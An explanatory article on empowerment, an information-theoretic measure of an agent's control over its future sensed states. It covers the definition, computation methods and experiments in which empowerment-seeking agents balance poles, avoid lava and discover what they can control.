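# Empowerment as an intrinsic objective: using control over future states in place of reward for survival, detecting control and acquiring skills

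## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over the part of its future that it will be able to sense. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and its unit is the bit. An agent whose actions make no difference to anything it later perceives has zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight situations, and can tell them apart, has three bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more outcomes.

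In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function, a way of ranking situations that a designer would not have to rewrite for every new task. They observed that many of the things people and animals strive for widen the range of what they can do next. Their examples were money, rank in a group of chimpanzees, and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player). Their rule of thumb for an agent with nothing more specific to go on was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Researchers have since used empowerment in place of reward to keep an agent alive, to show it which parts of the world it can control, and to teach it skills.

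### Reward and its replacement

An agent and its world form a loop. The agent acts, the action helps change the state of the world, the new state produces a sensor reading, and the agent chooses its next action based on that reading. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, adds an extrinsic reward to this loop, a score that comes from outside the agent and defines its task. A maze-running program might receive one point for reaching the exit and nothing anywhere else. The agent uses these scores to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it senses. The best policy collects the most reward over time.

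Someone has to design an extrinsic reward, and a reward for solving mazes doesn't help an agent learn to walk. An intrinsic objective replaces this reward with a quantity that the agent computes from its own interaction with the world and maximises in the same way. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) contrasts ad hoc reward functions with objectives based on the structure of the agent and its interaction with the environment. Curiosity is a familiar intrinsic objective, and *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a long introduction to the subject, carefully distinguishes empowerment from it. A curious agent leaves a place once it has nothing more to learn there, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to leave a place where it has many options, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

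Empowerment has two restrictions. First, control counts only if the agent can perceive it. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the effect, but if the person never perceives it, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to that person's empowerment. Second, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest picturing the agent without its controller. What remains is a body that could carry out any sequence of actions, and empowerment is a property of that body in its surroundings.

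### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a random quantity. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is seldom a surprise. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

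I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which gives the number of bits that knowing X reveals, on average, about Y.

Shannon's problem was to send messages over an unreliable line. A channel, in this theory, is a table of probabilities p(y|x): if the sender transmits x, how likely is the receiver to get y? How much information gets through depends on the channel and also on how the sender uses it, since a sender who transmits the same symbol every time conveys nothing over even a perfect line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by assuming the best possible use:

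C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Empowerment treats the agent as a sender that transmits to itself through the world. The message is a sequence of n actions, A. The received signal is the sensor reading S′ that follows the last action. If the world starts in state s, the n-step empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

the largest number of bits that the agent could imprint on its own later sensor reading. The number n is the horizon. Mutual information by itself is symmetric and picks up mere correlation, so Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention. The actions must vary independently of everything else in the system, and then whatever pattern turns up in the sensors can only have come from them.

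The quantity can be written as H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s), and Kiefer calls its two parts variety and controllability. It is large when many different outcomes are possible and the choice of action determines which one occurs. A television tuned to static adds nothing because the agent can't control what appears, and a door welded shut adds nothing because its state never varies. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent with high empowerment may therefore stay in a small area, as long as it can switch between many states there.

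Conditioning on s also matters. Suppose a button switches a lamp between on and off. If the agent knows the lamp is off, its choice to press the button or not determines whether it will see the lamp on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and the agent cannot tell which, the lamp ends up on half the time whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero even though the button works just as well.

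### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Once the action is known no uncertainty remains, so H(S′|A,s) = 0 and empowerment reduces to the largest entropy that the agent can give to its outcomes. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences at random. With N distinguishable outcomes within reach, then,

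E(s) = log₂ N.

The standard illustration, from Klyubin and colleagues, is an agent on an endless square grid that can step left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and that senses its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so the agent can reach only 61 cells. Its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

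If the agent is in the corner of a walled room, it can move away from the corner in only two directions, so the reachable cells form a triangle instead of a diamond. There are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 of them, and empowerment drops to log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. If the agent falls into a pit from which no action can free it, only one outcome is left, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Klyubin and colleagues treat death the same way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all of its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero without an explicit penalty for dying.

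Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra bit means twice as many outcomes, and a longer horizon on an open grid adds bits rather slowly. Ten steps give 221 cells, or 7.79 bits. Empowerment depends as much on what the agent can sense as on how it can move. If the agent on the open grid could read only its column, its 61 cells would reduce to 11 distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment would fall from 5.93 bits to 3.46. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, at a given horizon and resolution.

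The corner also shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum. In a single step, two of the five actions run into walls and a third is to stay put, so all three leave the agent where it is. An agent that picks among the five with equal probability therefore stays in place 60% of the time, and the mutual information between its actions and its later position is 1.37 bits. If it chose the two useful moves more often, so that all three outcomes were equally likely, the mutual information would reach its maximum of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

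### Noise

When actions do not always work, counting reachable states overstates control. Suppose an agent has two actions, one meant to turn a light on and the other to turn it off, and each fails 10% of the time by producing the other's result. Both states are reachable, so counting them gives 1 bit. But if the agent chooses each action half the time, the light's state has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits remain once the action is known (the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time). The difference is 0.53 bits. No other mixture of the two actions does better, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. At a failure rate of 50%, it would be zero. Sensor errors reduce empowerment as much as action failures do. If the sensor also misreads the light 10% of the time, the agent sees the wrong result 18% of the time and its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits.

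In this example, symmetry makes the best mixture of actions easy to guess. Usually it is harder to guess, and researchers find it with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe its use for empowerment as follows.

1. Give every action sequence some probability above zero, for instance the same one.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under this mixture.
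3. For each sequence a, compute how far its own outcomes depart from the mixture's: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], where the sum runs over the outcomes s′.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Take the average of d(a), recomputed under the new probabilities, as the estimate of empowerment, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing. (With natural logarithms, dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.)

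Each pass of the algorithm raises the probability of action sequences with distinctive outcomes and lowers the probability of sequences that duplicate the effects of others. If the noisy light switch starts with one action at 90% and the other at 10%, the agent's actions convey 0.21 bits. One pass raises this to 0.43 bits, a second raises it to 0.52, and further passes approach 0.53. The method needs the full table p(s′|a), with a row for every action sequence. The grid requires 3,125 rows for five steps and nearly ten million for ten, so computation becomes a separate problem in large worlds.

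### Acting blind and acting on feedback

All the figures so far are for open-loop empowerment, where the agent chooses the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without using what it senses along the way. Closed-loop empowerment lets each action depend on what the agent has sensed so far. In a deterministic world that the agent knows, it can reach the same final states either way, because it can already predict everything it will sense. Under noise, the difference can be large. A driver who fixed every turn of the wheel before setting off would soon crash, even though drivers who watch the road can control where they end up.

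In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a small world in which open-loop empowerment ranks two places in the wrong order. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. On one colour only the moves left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays trapped for a long time. Because a correct move sometimes leaves the agent where it was, an agent that does not observe its position soon loses track of which colour it is on and falls into the trap. They computed the exact open-loop empowerment for horizons of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. Yet an agent that observes its position can cross the square safely and reach many parts of it, so the square should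 rank above the corridor.

Gregor and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop learning agents in grids with random pushes. In a four-room grid 25 cells wide, with 25 steps, the open-loop agent achieved control equivalent to 4.7 distinguishable states and the closed-loop agent 45.9. On an open grid 6 cells wide, with 6 steps, they achieved 2.7 and 5.8. These numbers come from trained networks, so part of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned, but that doubt doesn't apply to the chessboard calculation. Salge and colleagues had guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Their guess about the difference holds for the deterministic mazes of the early literature but fails once there is more than a little noise.

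Feedback also calls for different mathematics. Suppose the sensor readings are coin flips that the agent cannot influence, and the agent copies each reading into its next action. Actions and readings now share a good deal of information, but all the influence runs from the world to the agent. The remedy is directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. It adds up, step by step, only what the actions so far reveal about the next reading beyond what earlier readings already revealed:

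I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

This quantity is zero for the copying agent, as it should be. Closed-loop empowerment is its maximum over all policies that can depend on the agent's observations, and Abel and colleagues treat it as the proper general definition of empowerment. For the same outcomes, closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can use its observations can also ignore them.

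### Potential and effective empowerment

The maximum in these definitions scores a state and does not predict what the agent will do, so an agent on the open grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment even if it never moves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the closed-loop measure to a human who shares a world with a robot, warns against treating the maximising policy as a forecast of the human's behaviour.

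Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish two quantities that much of the literature conflates. Potential empowerment is the control that an agent could exert from a given state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves from that state, so it is a property of the behaviours rather than of the state. The paper illustrates the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The summit has high potential empowerment because a hiker there could take any of many trails, so a hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs up and stays there. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment goes down by a different trail each time.

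For the formal version they describe behaviour by skills. A skill is a policy that a label z selects, so that different labels produce different behaviour. The agent starts in s₀, draws a label at random and follows the skill, and S₊ is the state it occupies at a random later moment, with earlier moments more likely than distant ones. Then

effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊ | s₀) for the skills the agent has,

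potential empowerment = the maximum of that quantity over all possible sets of skills.

Suppose an agent in the open grid has four skills, each of which walks to a different cell and never fails. Measured by the agent's position after five steps, its effective empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while its potential empowerment in the same state is 5.93 bits. Any set of skills gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state in which the skills begin, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses learned skills as probes for this purpose. The paper also notes that "behaviour" has variously meant the next action alone, a whole sequence of actions, or the choice of a reactive policy, and two empowerment figures are comparable only if they use the same meaning.

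The agent's beliefs about the world also matter. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's own estimates, and adds that neither quite measures what the agent can actually do. Gregor and colleagues make the same point about learning. An agent gains nothing from a possibility it cannot learn to exploit, so it should head for the states where it will have the most control after learning, which may not be the states where it has the most control now.

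An agent can thus maximise empowerment in more than one way, and the proposed uses rely on different ones. It can move to states of high potential empowerment, receiving each state's score as its reward. The survival use relies on this, since an agent that has died, got stuck or fallen over can do little or nothing. Seeking such states also leads a simulated cart to keep a pole balanced. Or the agent can raise its effective empowerment by improving its behaviours so that their outcomes become more varied and easier to tell apart. Skill learning does this by training the agent's skills until an observer could infer each skill's label from the states it leads to. Klyubin and colleagues explored a third way in their companion paper, which is to change the agent's sensors and actuators.

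### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues sorted the claims behind this research into three hypotheses and said that no work had yet settled any of them.

The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. The reasoning is that natural selection gives sparse feedback and cannot prepare an animal for every situation, so a general preference for keeping options open would be useful. Salge and his co-authors do not make the stronger claim that animals actually compute empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) offers some support from people, reporting that children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability, the two ingredients of empowerment, when they intervene on a system to learn how it works. This sensitivity does not show that they maximise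 the combination of the two.

According to the evolutionary hypothesis, adaptation shapes an organism's body in ways that increase its empowerment. Senses that detect nothing the animal can affect use energy without adding control, so selection should remove them, as it has reduced the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness. Salge and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis by evolving simulated agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment increases.

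The AI hypothesis matters most for replacing reward. It states that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation that still produces behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". Its proposers named one clear exception, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a goal state that offers few options. Ji and colleagues have since analysed the hypothesis mathematically and found that it holds in some settings and fails in others.

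One of these hypotheses can be true without the others, and the same applies to the three uses, so survival, the detection of control and the learning of skills each need their own evidence. A robot might keep its balance by seeking empowerment even if no animal has ever sought it. An agent might learn a wide range of skills but have no tendency to stay alive, or it might correctly detect what it can control when none of it is relevant to its task.

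## The case that seeking control keeps an agent alive

A dead agent can't change anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment will therefore avoid dying. It will usually keep some distance from danger too, because an agent in danger can reach fewer outcomes. The designer of an ordinary reward must anticipate each danger and set a penalty for it, whereas the empowerment calculation gives zero for death by burning, starving or falling off a cliff.

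Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, restrict the claim to "survival-type" scenarios, in which a system must stay inside some region for as long as possible and a wrong action (or no action) makes it leave. They also explain why the strategy can work for an agent with little foresight. In a smooth physical system, empowerment changes gradually from state to state, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can still tell which direction leads to safer states. They do not specify which systems are smooth enough for this.

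A dead agent has zero empowerment, but a state in which the agent can die may still have some. Jung and colleagues work through a state with two actions, one that leaves the agent where it is and one that kills it. This state has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon they computed, from one step to five, because the agent can choose between two outcomes, being alive and being dead. An agent that picked its actions at random would survive five steps on average once in 32 attempts, but this doesn't lower the score, since empowerment assumes the best use of the actions. Death counts as one of the outcomes the agent can bring about, and the agent avoids it because of everything it could no longer do afterwards. The argument that seeking control keeps an agent alive is therefore weaker when a living agent can bring about fewer outcomes, and an agent that is alive but paralysed scores the same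 as a dead one.

### A pole on a cart

Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea in 2008 on a standard exercise from control engineering. A pole is hinged to the top of a wheeled cart, and a controller must keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right along a track. Designers normally reward the controller for keeping the pole near vertical, but here it was given no such goal. Its two possible actions were a 10-newton push to the left or to the right, and it scored each state of the cart and pole as follows.

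1. Simulate every possible sequence of ten pushes from that state. With two choices at each step there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. (Small differences at the start grow quickly, so the simulation covers 625 slightly different starting points around the state.)
2. After the tenth push, read off the angle of the pole and nothing else, and sort it into one of 101 equal bins.
3. Compute the channel capacity from sequences to bins with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The result is the state's ten-step empowerment, which can't exceed log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits.

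The controller computed which state each of the two pushes would lead to, scored both states, and made the push that led to the higher score. It then repeated this from the new state. It used the 1,024 sequences only to score the states and never carried them out.

The controller kept the pole up. For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical, and it drops abruptly to zero at a certain angle. Beyond that angle, pushes of this strength can't stop the pole from falling, so all 1,024 sequences end in the same reading. Near the vertical, the controller can tip the pole either way or hold it up, so the sequences end at many different angles. A push that brings a leaning pole back towards the vertical therefore tends to raise empowerment. The controller looks only eleven steps ahead (one real push and ten simulated ones) and has no overall plan to balance the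 pole.

The vertical position does not have quite the highest score, though. If the pole may also be moving at the start, some leaning states score up to 0.07 bits more. In these states the pole is already swinging back towards the vertical, and ten pushes can spread it over slightly more angles. An experimenter can place the pole in such a state by hand, but the controller's own pushes can't get it there in a continuing run or keep it there, so these states don't lead the controller to drop the pole. Klyubin and colleagues compare them to "Garden of Eden" states, which in the theory of dynamical systems are states with no predecessor. The best states that the controller can reach and hold lie around the vertical. Its success thus depends on the mechanics of the cart as well as on empowerment. In a machine whose highest-scoring states were easy to reach but impossible to hold, the same rule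 could lead to a fall.

### A pendulum, a bicycle and a handstand

The cart-pole controller sorted angles into bins and used an exact model of the physics. Jung and colleagues extended the method to continuous states, where angles and speeds can take any value, by estimating the capacity from random samples. They had to add a little noise to the simulated physics because without it, every action sequence leads to a distinct outcome, and all states where this happens get the same maximum score.

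The first machine was a pendulum that starts out hanging straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The agent could apply five levels of torque (turning force) and looked three steps ahead, so it had 125 sequences of actions to consider. It rocked the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy, swung it up, and balanced it for the rest of a 20-second trial. The pendulum moved in nearly the same way as it did under a controller that was given the goal and had computed the fastest way to reach it.

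The bicycle task is closer to a test of survival, because a fall is permanent. The bicycle moves forward at constant speed, the rider can shift their weight or turn the handlebar, and a lean of more than 12 degrees counts as a fall. Jung and colleagues started it from 143 combinations of lean and sideways speed, and an agent with a three-step horizon kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the failures, no rider could have prevented the fall. One failure was avoidable, and it disappeared when they took more samples.

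The third machine was the acrobot, a simulated gymnast that hangs from a bar and can exert force only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. Besides two strengths of torque, the agent's actions included a balancing controller that the researchers had derived from the equations of the handstand. That controller may well explain why the acrobot stayed up, but it can't explain the swing-up, because it is useless far from the handstand.

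In all three tests the agent knew the physics. Jung and colleagues then repeated only the pendulum test with an agent that had to learn the physics from experience. The agent fitted a statistical model that also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. The less certain an action's result, the closer the program moved that action's score to the maximum, so the agent tried actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. It reached the upright position after about 250 steps and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. R-MAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that received a reward for reaching the top, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the state space, but ended with somewhat better scores on that reward.

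Some of that speed is due to the empowerment agent's model, which could generalise from one state to similar ones, while R-MAX had to visit its grid cells one by one. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of learning to survive. A pendulum that falls can swing up again, so the agent loses only time while it finds out what its actions do. An agent on a bicycle can't know that a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment until its model includes falls, and it would have to learn about them without falling.

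### Bridges, islands and caves

An agent can also gain options by changing the world around it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, built a world of cubic blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The agent had an exact model of this world and twelve possible actions, which let it walk, pick up a neighbouring block, put it down, destroy it or do nothing. Fifteen steps allow about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the program tried 1,000 at random from each candidate state and counted the different positions the agent ended up in. The agent then took the action that led to the state with the highest count.

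The same controller behaved differently in different bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and stacked it into staircases. An agent that could fly had no use for blocks and cleared them out of its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could never have climbed out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could have dug down to, because empowerment counts outcomes the agent can't come back from, including death. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which the agent could return.

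The survival tests added lava, which kills an agent that stands next to it. The only penalty for dying was that the agent's commands no longer moved it. In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of the land. Nearly all agents immediately took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and walked across. Each of these actions increased the number of places the agent could reach, so it built a bridge even though it only compared states one action away.

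In another world, the lava spread every five turns. Some agents put down a block and stood on it, others dug a cave and closed the roof behind them, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues concede that a large penalty for touching lava would also have taught an agent to avoid it. But they argue that the penalty would teach the agent nothing else, whereas theirs also dug tunnels and built bridges to regain its mobility, with no separate reward for either.

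None of the agents died, but they could simulate the lava's spread without error and lived in a small world where a late response was good enough. Distant lava hardly affected the scores. Each available action left between 55 and 65 positions within reach, so chance differences in the sampling could determine what the agent did. The agents began to respond only when the lava reduced the area they could reach in fifteen steps.

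### Sensitivity to small pushes

Why should the most empowered state so often be the one that an engineer would have chosen as the goal? Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derived an answer for agents whose pushes are weak compared with the other forces at work. They follow the path that the system would take if the agent did nothing, and calculate how much a small push at each moment would change the later state. For small pushes and small random noise, empowerment then takes a form that engineers know from radio channels:

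E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P.

Here ρᵢ measures how strongly the later state responds to pushes of one kind, σᵢ is the power the agent spends on them, and P is the total power it has. The agent has to divide its power among the different kinds of push in the best way. With a single kind of push and one unit of power, a response of 1 gives half a bit and a response of 15 gives 2 bits. (The formula itself gives natural units, each worth 1.44 bits.)

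A state is highly empowered, then, if small pushes there have large effects. Physicists describe a related property with Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical starting states drift apart. Tiomkin and colleagues show that, over a very long horizon, a version of empowerment that follows the effect of a single push reduces to Lyapunov exponents for the directions in which the agent can push. This explains the pole and the pendulum, since gravity amplifies a small nudge in either direction at the top but cancels it at the bottom.

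The calculation also takes much less computation with the formula, and Tiomkin and colleagues used it to swing up and balance three machines. The first was a pendulum whose motor was limited to 1 newton-metre, against a torque of up to 9.8 from gravity. With a horizon of half a second, the agent rocked it upright in about 13 seconds. The second was a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, essentially the same machine as the acrobot. The agent balanced it without a ready-made balancing action, which removes most of the doubt about the earlier handstand. The third was a cart with a pole that started hanging down.

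The same mathematics shows that seeking control can lead an agent away from safety. A pendulum is safest hanging down, where it stays without effort, but an agent that seeks empowerment moves it to the most precarious position available. If the pendulum would shatter when it first fell, this would be a poor way to preserve it. A bicycle has no safe resting position, and its rider either balances or falls, so staying in control requires the same actions as staying up. The same is true of the 2008 cart-pole, where the pole either stays up or falls onto the cart. These two experiments support the survival argument for systems of this kind. The pendulums, the acrobot and the later cart-pole all started out hanging safely, and the agent left that position every time.

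Animals often survive by giving up options for a while. A hibernating bear can do very little for months. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over anything, but the operation may save their life. In the block world, some agents escaped the lava on an island of one block and then did nothing, because every alternative was worse. An agent with a short horizon would have no reason to give up its freedom to roam and enter a shelter before a storm arrived.

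Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes an agent only to the points where the system is most sensitive. They doubt that choosing the best next state would be enough to control something as complex as a humanoid robot. They suggest combining empowerment with explicit goals, using empowerment to put the agent in a good position to pursue those goals.

### Crossing a windy bridge

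Noise creates another difficulty because the route to safety may be narrow. The experiments described so far all used open-loop empowerment, which makes a narrow route look like a trap even when the agent could easily walk along it, as with the chessboard square described by Gregor and colleagues.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed a closed-loop measure to correct this. Process empowerment scores a state by the best set of policies that can respond to each sensor reading along the way:

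E(s) = max I(S′; A, S₁…S_T | s),

where A stands for the actions, S₁…S_T for the readings during the sequence, and S′ for the final reading. They compute it with an extended version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which improves the policies for the different time steps in turn until the values stop changing.

In the main example, a three-cell bridge over deadly water connects a small area on the left to a large open one on the right, and wind sometimes blows the agent into a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, so an agent that follows it stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so an agent that follows it crosses. The gap between the two measures widens as the wind gets stronger.

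Tiomkin and colleagues also used empowerment as a safeguard for a controller designed for an easier problem. In one test, they put a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in a corridor where the original controller only moved right. When they used empowerment to choose some of the actions, the agent found its way around the obstacle. With a 20% chance of a random disturbance at each step, only process empowerment still worked. In another test, the controller drove around a racetrack but steered off it at certain points, which was fatal. At a noise level of 25%, process empowerment kept the agent on the track, while open-loop empowerment failed almost completely.

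These worlds are small grids with known rules. Tiomkin and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in process empowerment. It counts the intermediate readings together with the actions, so it can count what the agent only observed as control. Suppose a coin lands in front of the agent and stays there. The agent has no influence on the coin, but its first look at the coin predicts its last, so process empowerment is 1 bit, while directed information would be zero. Tiomkin and colleagues would prefer a version that counts only the effect of the actions, but they don't yet have an equally convenient way to compute it.

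### Dangers beyond the horizon

Feedback doesn't help against a danger beyond the agent's horizon. Suppose the agent on the open grid has a horizon of five steps and a battery that lasts twenty, and the only charger is ten cells away. While the battery has at least five steps left, the agent can reach 61 cells and has 5.93 bits of empowerment wherever it goes, so it has no reason to head for the charger. When four steps of charge are left, it can reach only 41 cells, and its empowerment falls to 5.36 bits. Over the next four steps, its empowerment falls to 4.64, 3.70, 2.32 and finally zero. By the time the agent has a reason to recharge, it is too late unless it happens to be close to the charger.

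An agent can keep a pole from falling with a short horizon, because the pole falls within moments. Hunger, illness and winter take longer to do harm, so an agent that looks only a short way ahead can miss them. It can also miss opportunities: Jung and colleagues point out that an agent will usually miss a "gateway", a particular place that opens up new possibilities, unless the gateway is within its horizon.

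The usual reply, which answers the objection in principle, is to measure empowerment over a longer horizon. Klyubin and colleagues consider a predator chasing its prey. The chase uses time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short run. But a successful hunt prolongs the predator's life and so gives it more time to act, which increases its empowerment over a long enough horizon. By the same reasoning, an agent with a long horizon would recharge its battery, look for food and spend the winter in a den without needing a separate goal for each.

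Calculating empowerment can take a lot of computation in practice. An agent with five actions and a horizon of 25 steps has about 300 quadrillion sequences to consider. Salge and colleagues reduced the computation by trying a fixed number of sequences, but a longer horizon usually makes more outcomes reachable, and a fixed sample misses more of them. Their shortcut also doesn't directly apply to noisy worlds.

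A long horizon can also remove the differences in score between neighbouring states that guide the agent. In a walled room of 11 by 11 cells, an agent with a horizon of 20 steps can reach all 121 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores 6.92 bits. The score would still distinguish a live agent from a doomed one, but the agent could no longer use it to choose which way to step. Someone therefore has to choose a suitable horizon. Jung and colleagues chose the shortest one that produced the desired effect in each experiment, which requires knowing the desired effect.

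Animals seem to survive through homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as body temperature and blood sugar, rather than by looking months ahead. Hunger makes an animal eat long before it risks starving, without the animal having to work out what it will be able to do next month. Klyubin and colleagues liken homeostasis to the behaviour of the cart-pole controller, which held the pole near the vertical much as a body holds its temperature near 37 degrees, although nobody had given it a target. They suggest that evolution might likewise have favoured whatever preserved an organism's options over long periods, and then condensed the result into simple drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. However, no such drive evolves in any of their experiments.

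If they are right, hunger does for an animal what a longer horizon would do, with far less computation. A designer could give a robot an equivalent rule, such as recharging when the battery falls below 30%, but the robot would then have a supplied goal and would no longer rely on empowerment alone. Salge and colleagues also accept that specific drives have a role. They write that a real animal would more likely avoid lava because it hurts than because it thought about its future options. They think empowerment is useful in new situations, for which neither evolution nor a designer has provided a drive.

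## The case that empowerment shows an agent what it can control

Most of the agents that stayed alive or upright in these experiments had an exact model of their world, so they could predict what each action would do. An agent without such a model first has to find out which of the changes it perceives were caused by its own actions. If a lamp comes on just after the agent presses a switch, the switch may have turned it on, or the lamp may have been about to come on anyway. Supporters of empowerment argue that an agent that seeks control will learn to tell these cases apart.

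### Causes and coincidences

Suppose a bell rings at random in half of all minutes, and food arrives after every ring. An agent presses a lever each time it hears the bell. The lever does nothing, but the agent's presses match the arrival of food perfectly, with a mutual information of 1 bit. Empowerment is calculated as if the agent ignored the bell and chose freely, for instance by tossing a coin. Food then arrives half the time whether or not the agent presses, so the lever gives the agent 0 bits of control over its food.

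This calculation relies on the interventionist idea of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put this idea into mathematical form. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent can also use records of its ordinary behaviour, but only if nothing influences both its actions and its later readings, as the bell does in the example.

Another way to make an agent learn about its surroundings is to reward novelty, meaning sensor readings that are new to the agent or that it failed to predict. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* points to a classic failure of such rewards, the "noisy TV" problem. Static on a screen never repeats, so it can keep a novelty-seeking agent watching indefinitely, even though it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment.

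The two objectives also differ when the agent has some influence. Suppose a television's remote control has a single button, which jumps to one of 999 other channels at random. The agent can choose only whether to change the channel, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, however many channels there are. A television with eight channels and a key for each gives it 3 bits. An agent that seeks novelty would prefer the first television, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the second.

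### Boxes and tools

Klyubin and colleagues tested this in 2005 by putting a box on the open grid, where an agent with a five-step horizon normally has 5.93 bits of empowerment in every cell. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position, and mapped the agent's empowerment for each combination.

| | Agent can't sense the box | Agent can sense the box |
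|---|---|---|
| Box can't move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

From the cell next to an immovable box, the agent can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells directly behind it, which are now out of range because the agent has to go around the box. The empowerment map is the same whether or not the agent can sense the box, since the position of an object that never moves carries no information about the agent's actions.

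A box that the agent can push but can't sense doesn't change its empowerment, because the agent moves as freely as it would on an empty grid and never perceives what it does to the box. If it can also sense the box, each outcome is a combination of the agent's position and the box's position, and the agent can reach about 221 combinations from the best cells. That gives 7.79 bits, as much as the agent would have on the empty grid with a horizon of ten steps. Empowerment rises as the agent gets closer to the box, so if the box is near enough to affect the five-step calculation, an agent that moves to increase its empowerment will walk up to the box, even though its program contains no rule about boxes or pushing.

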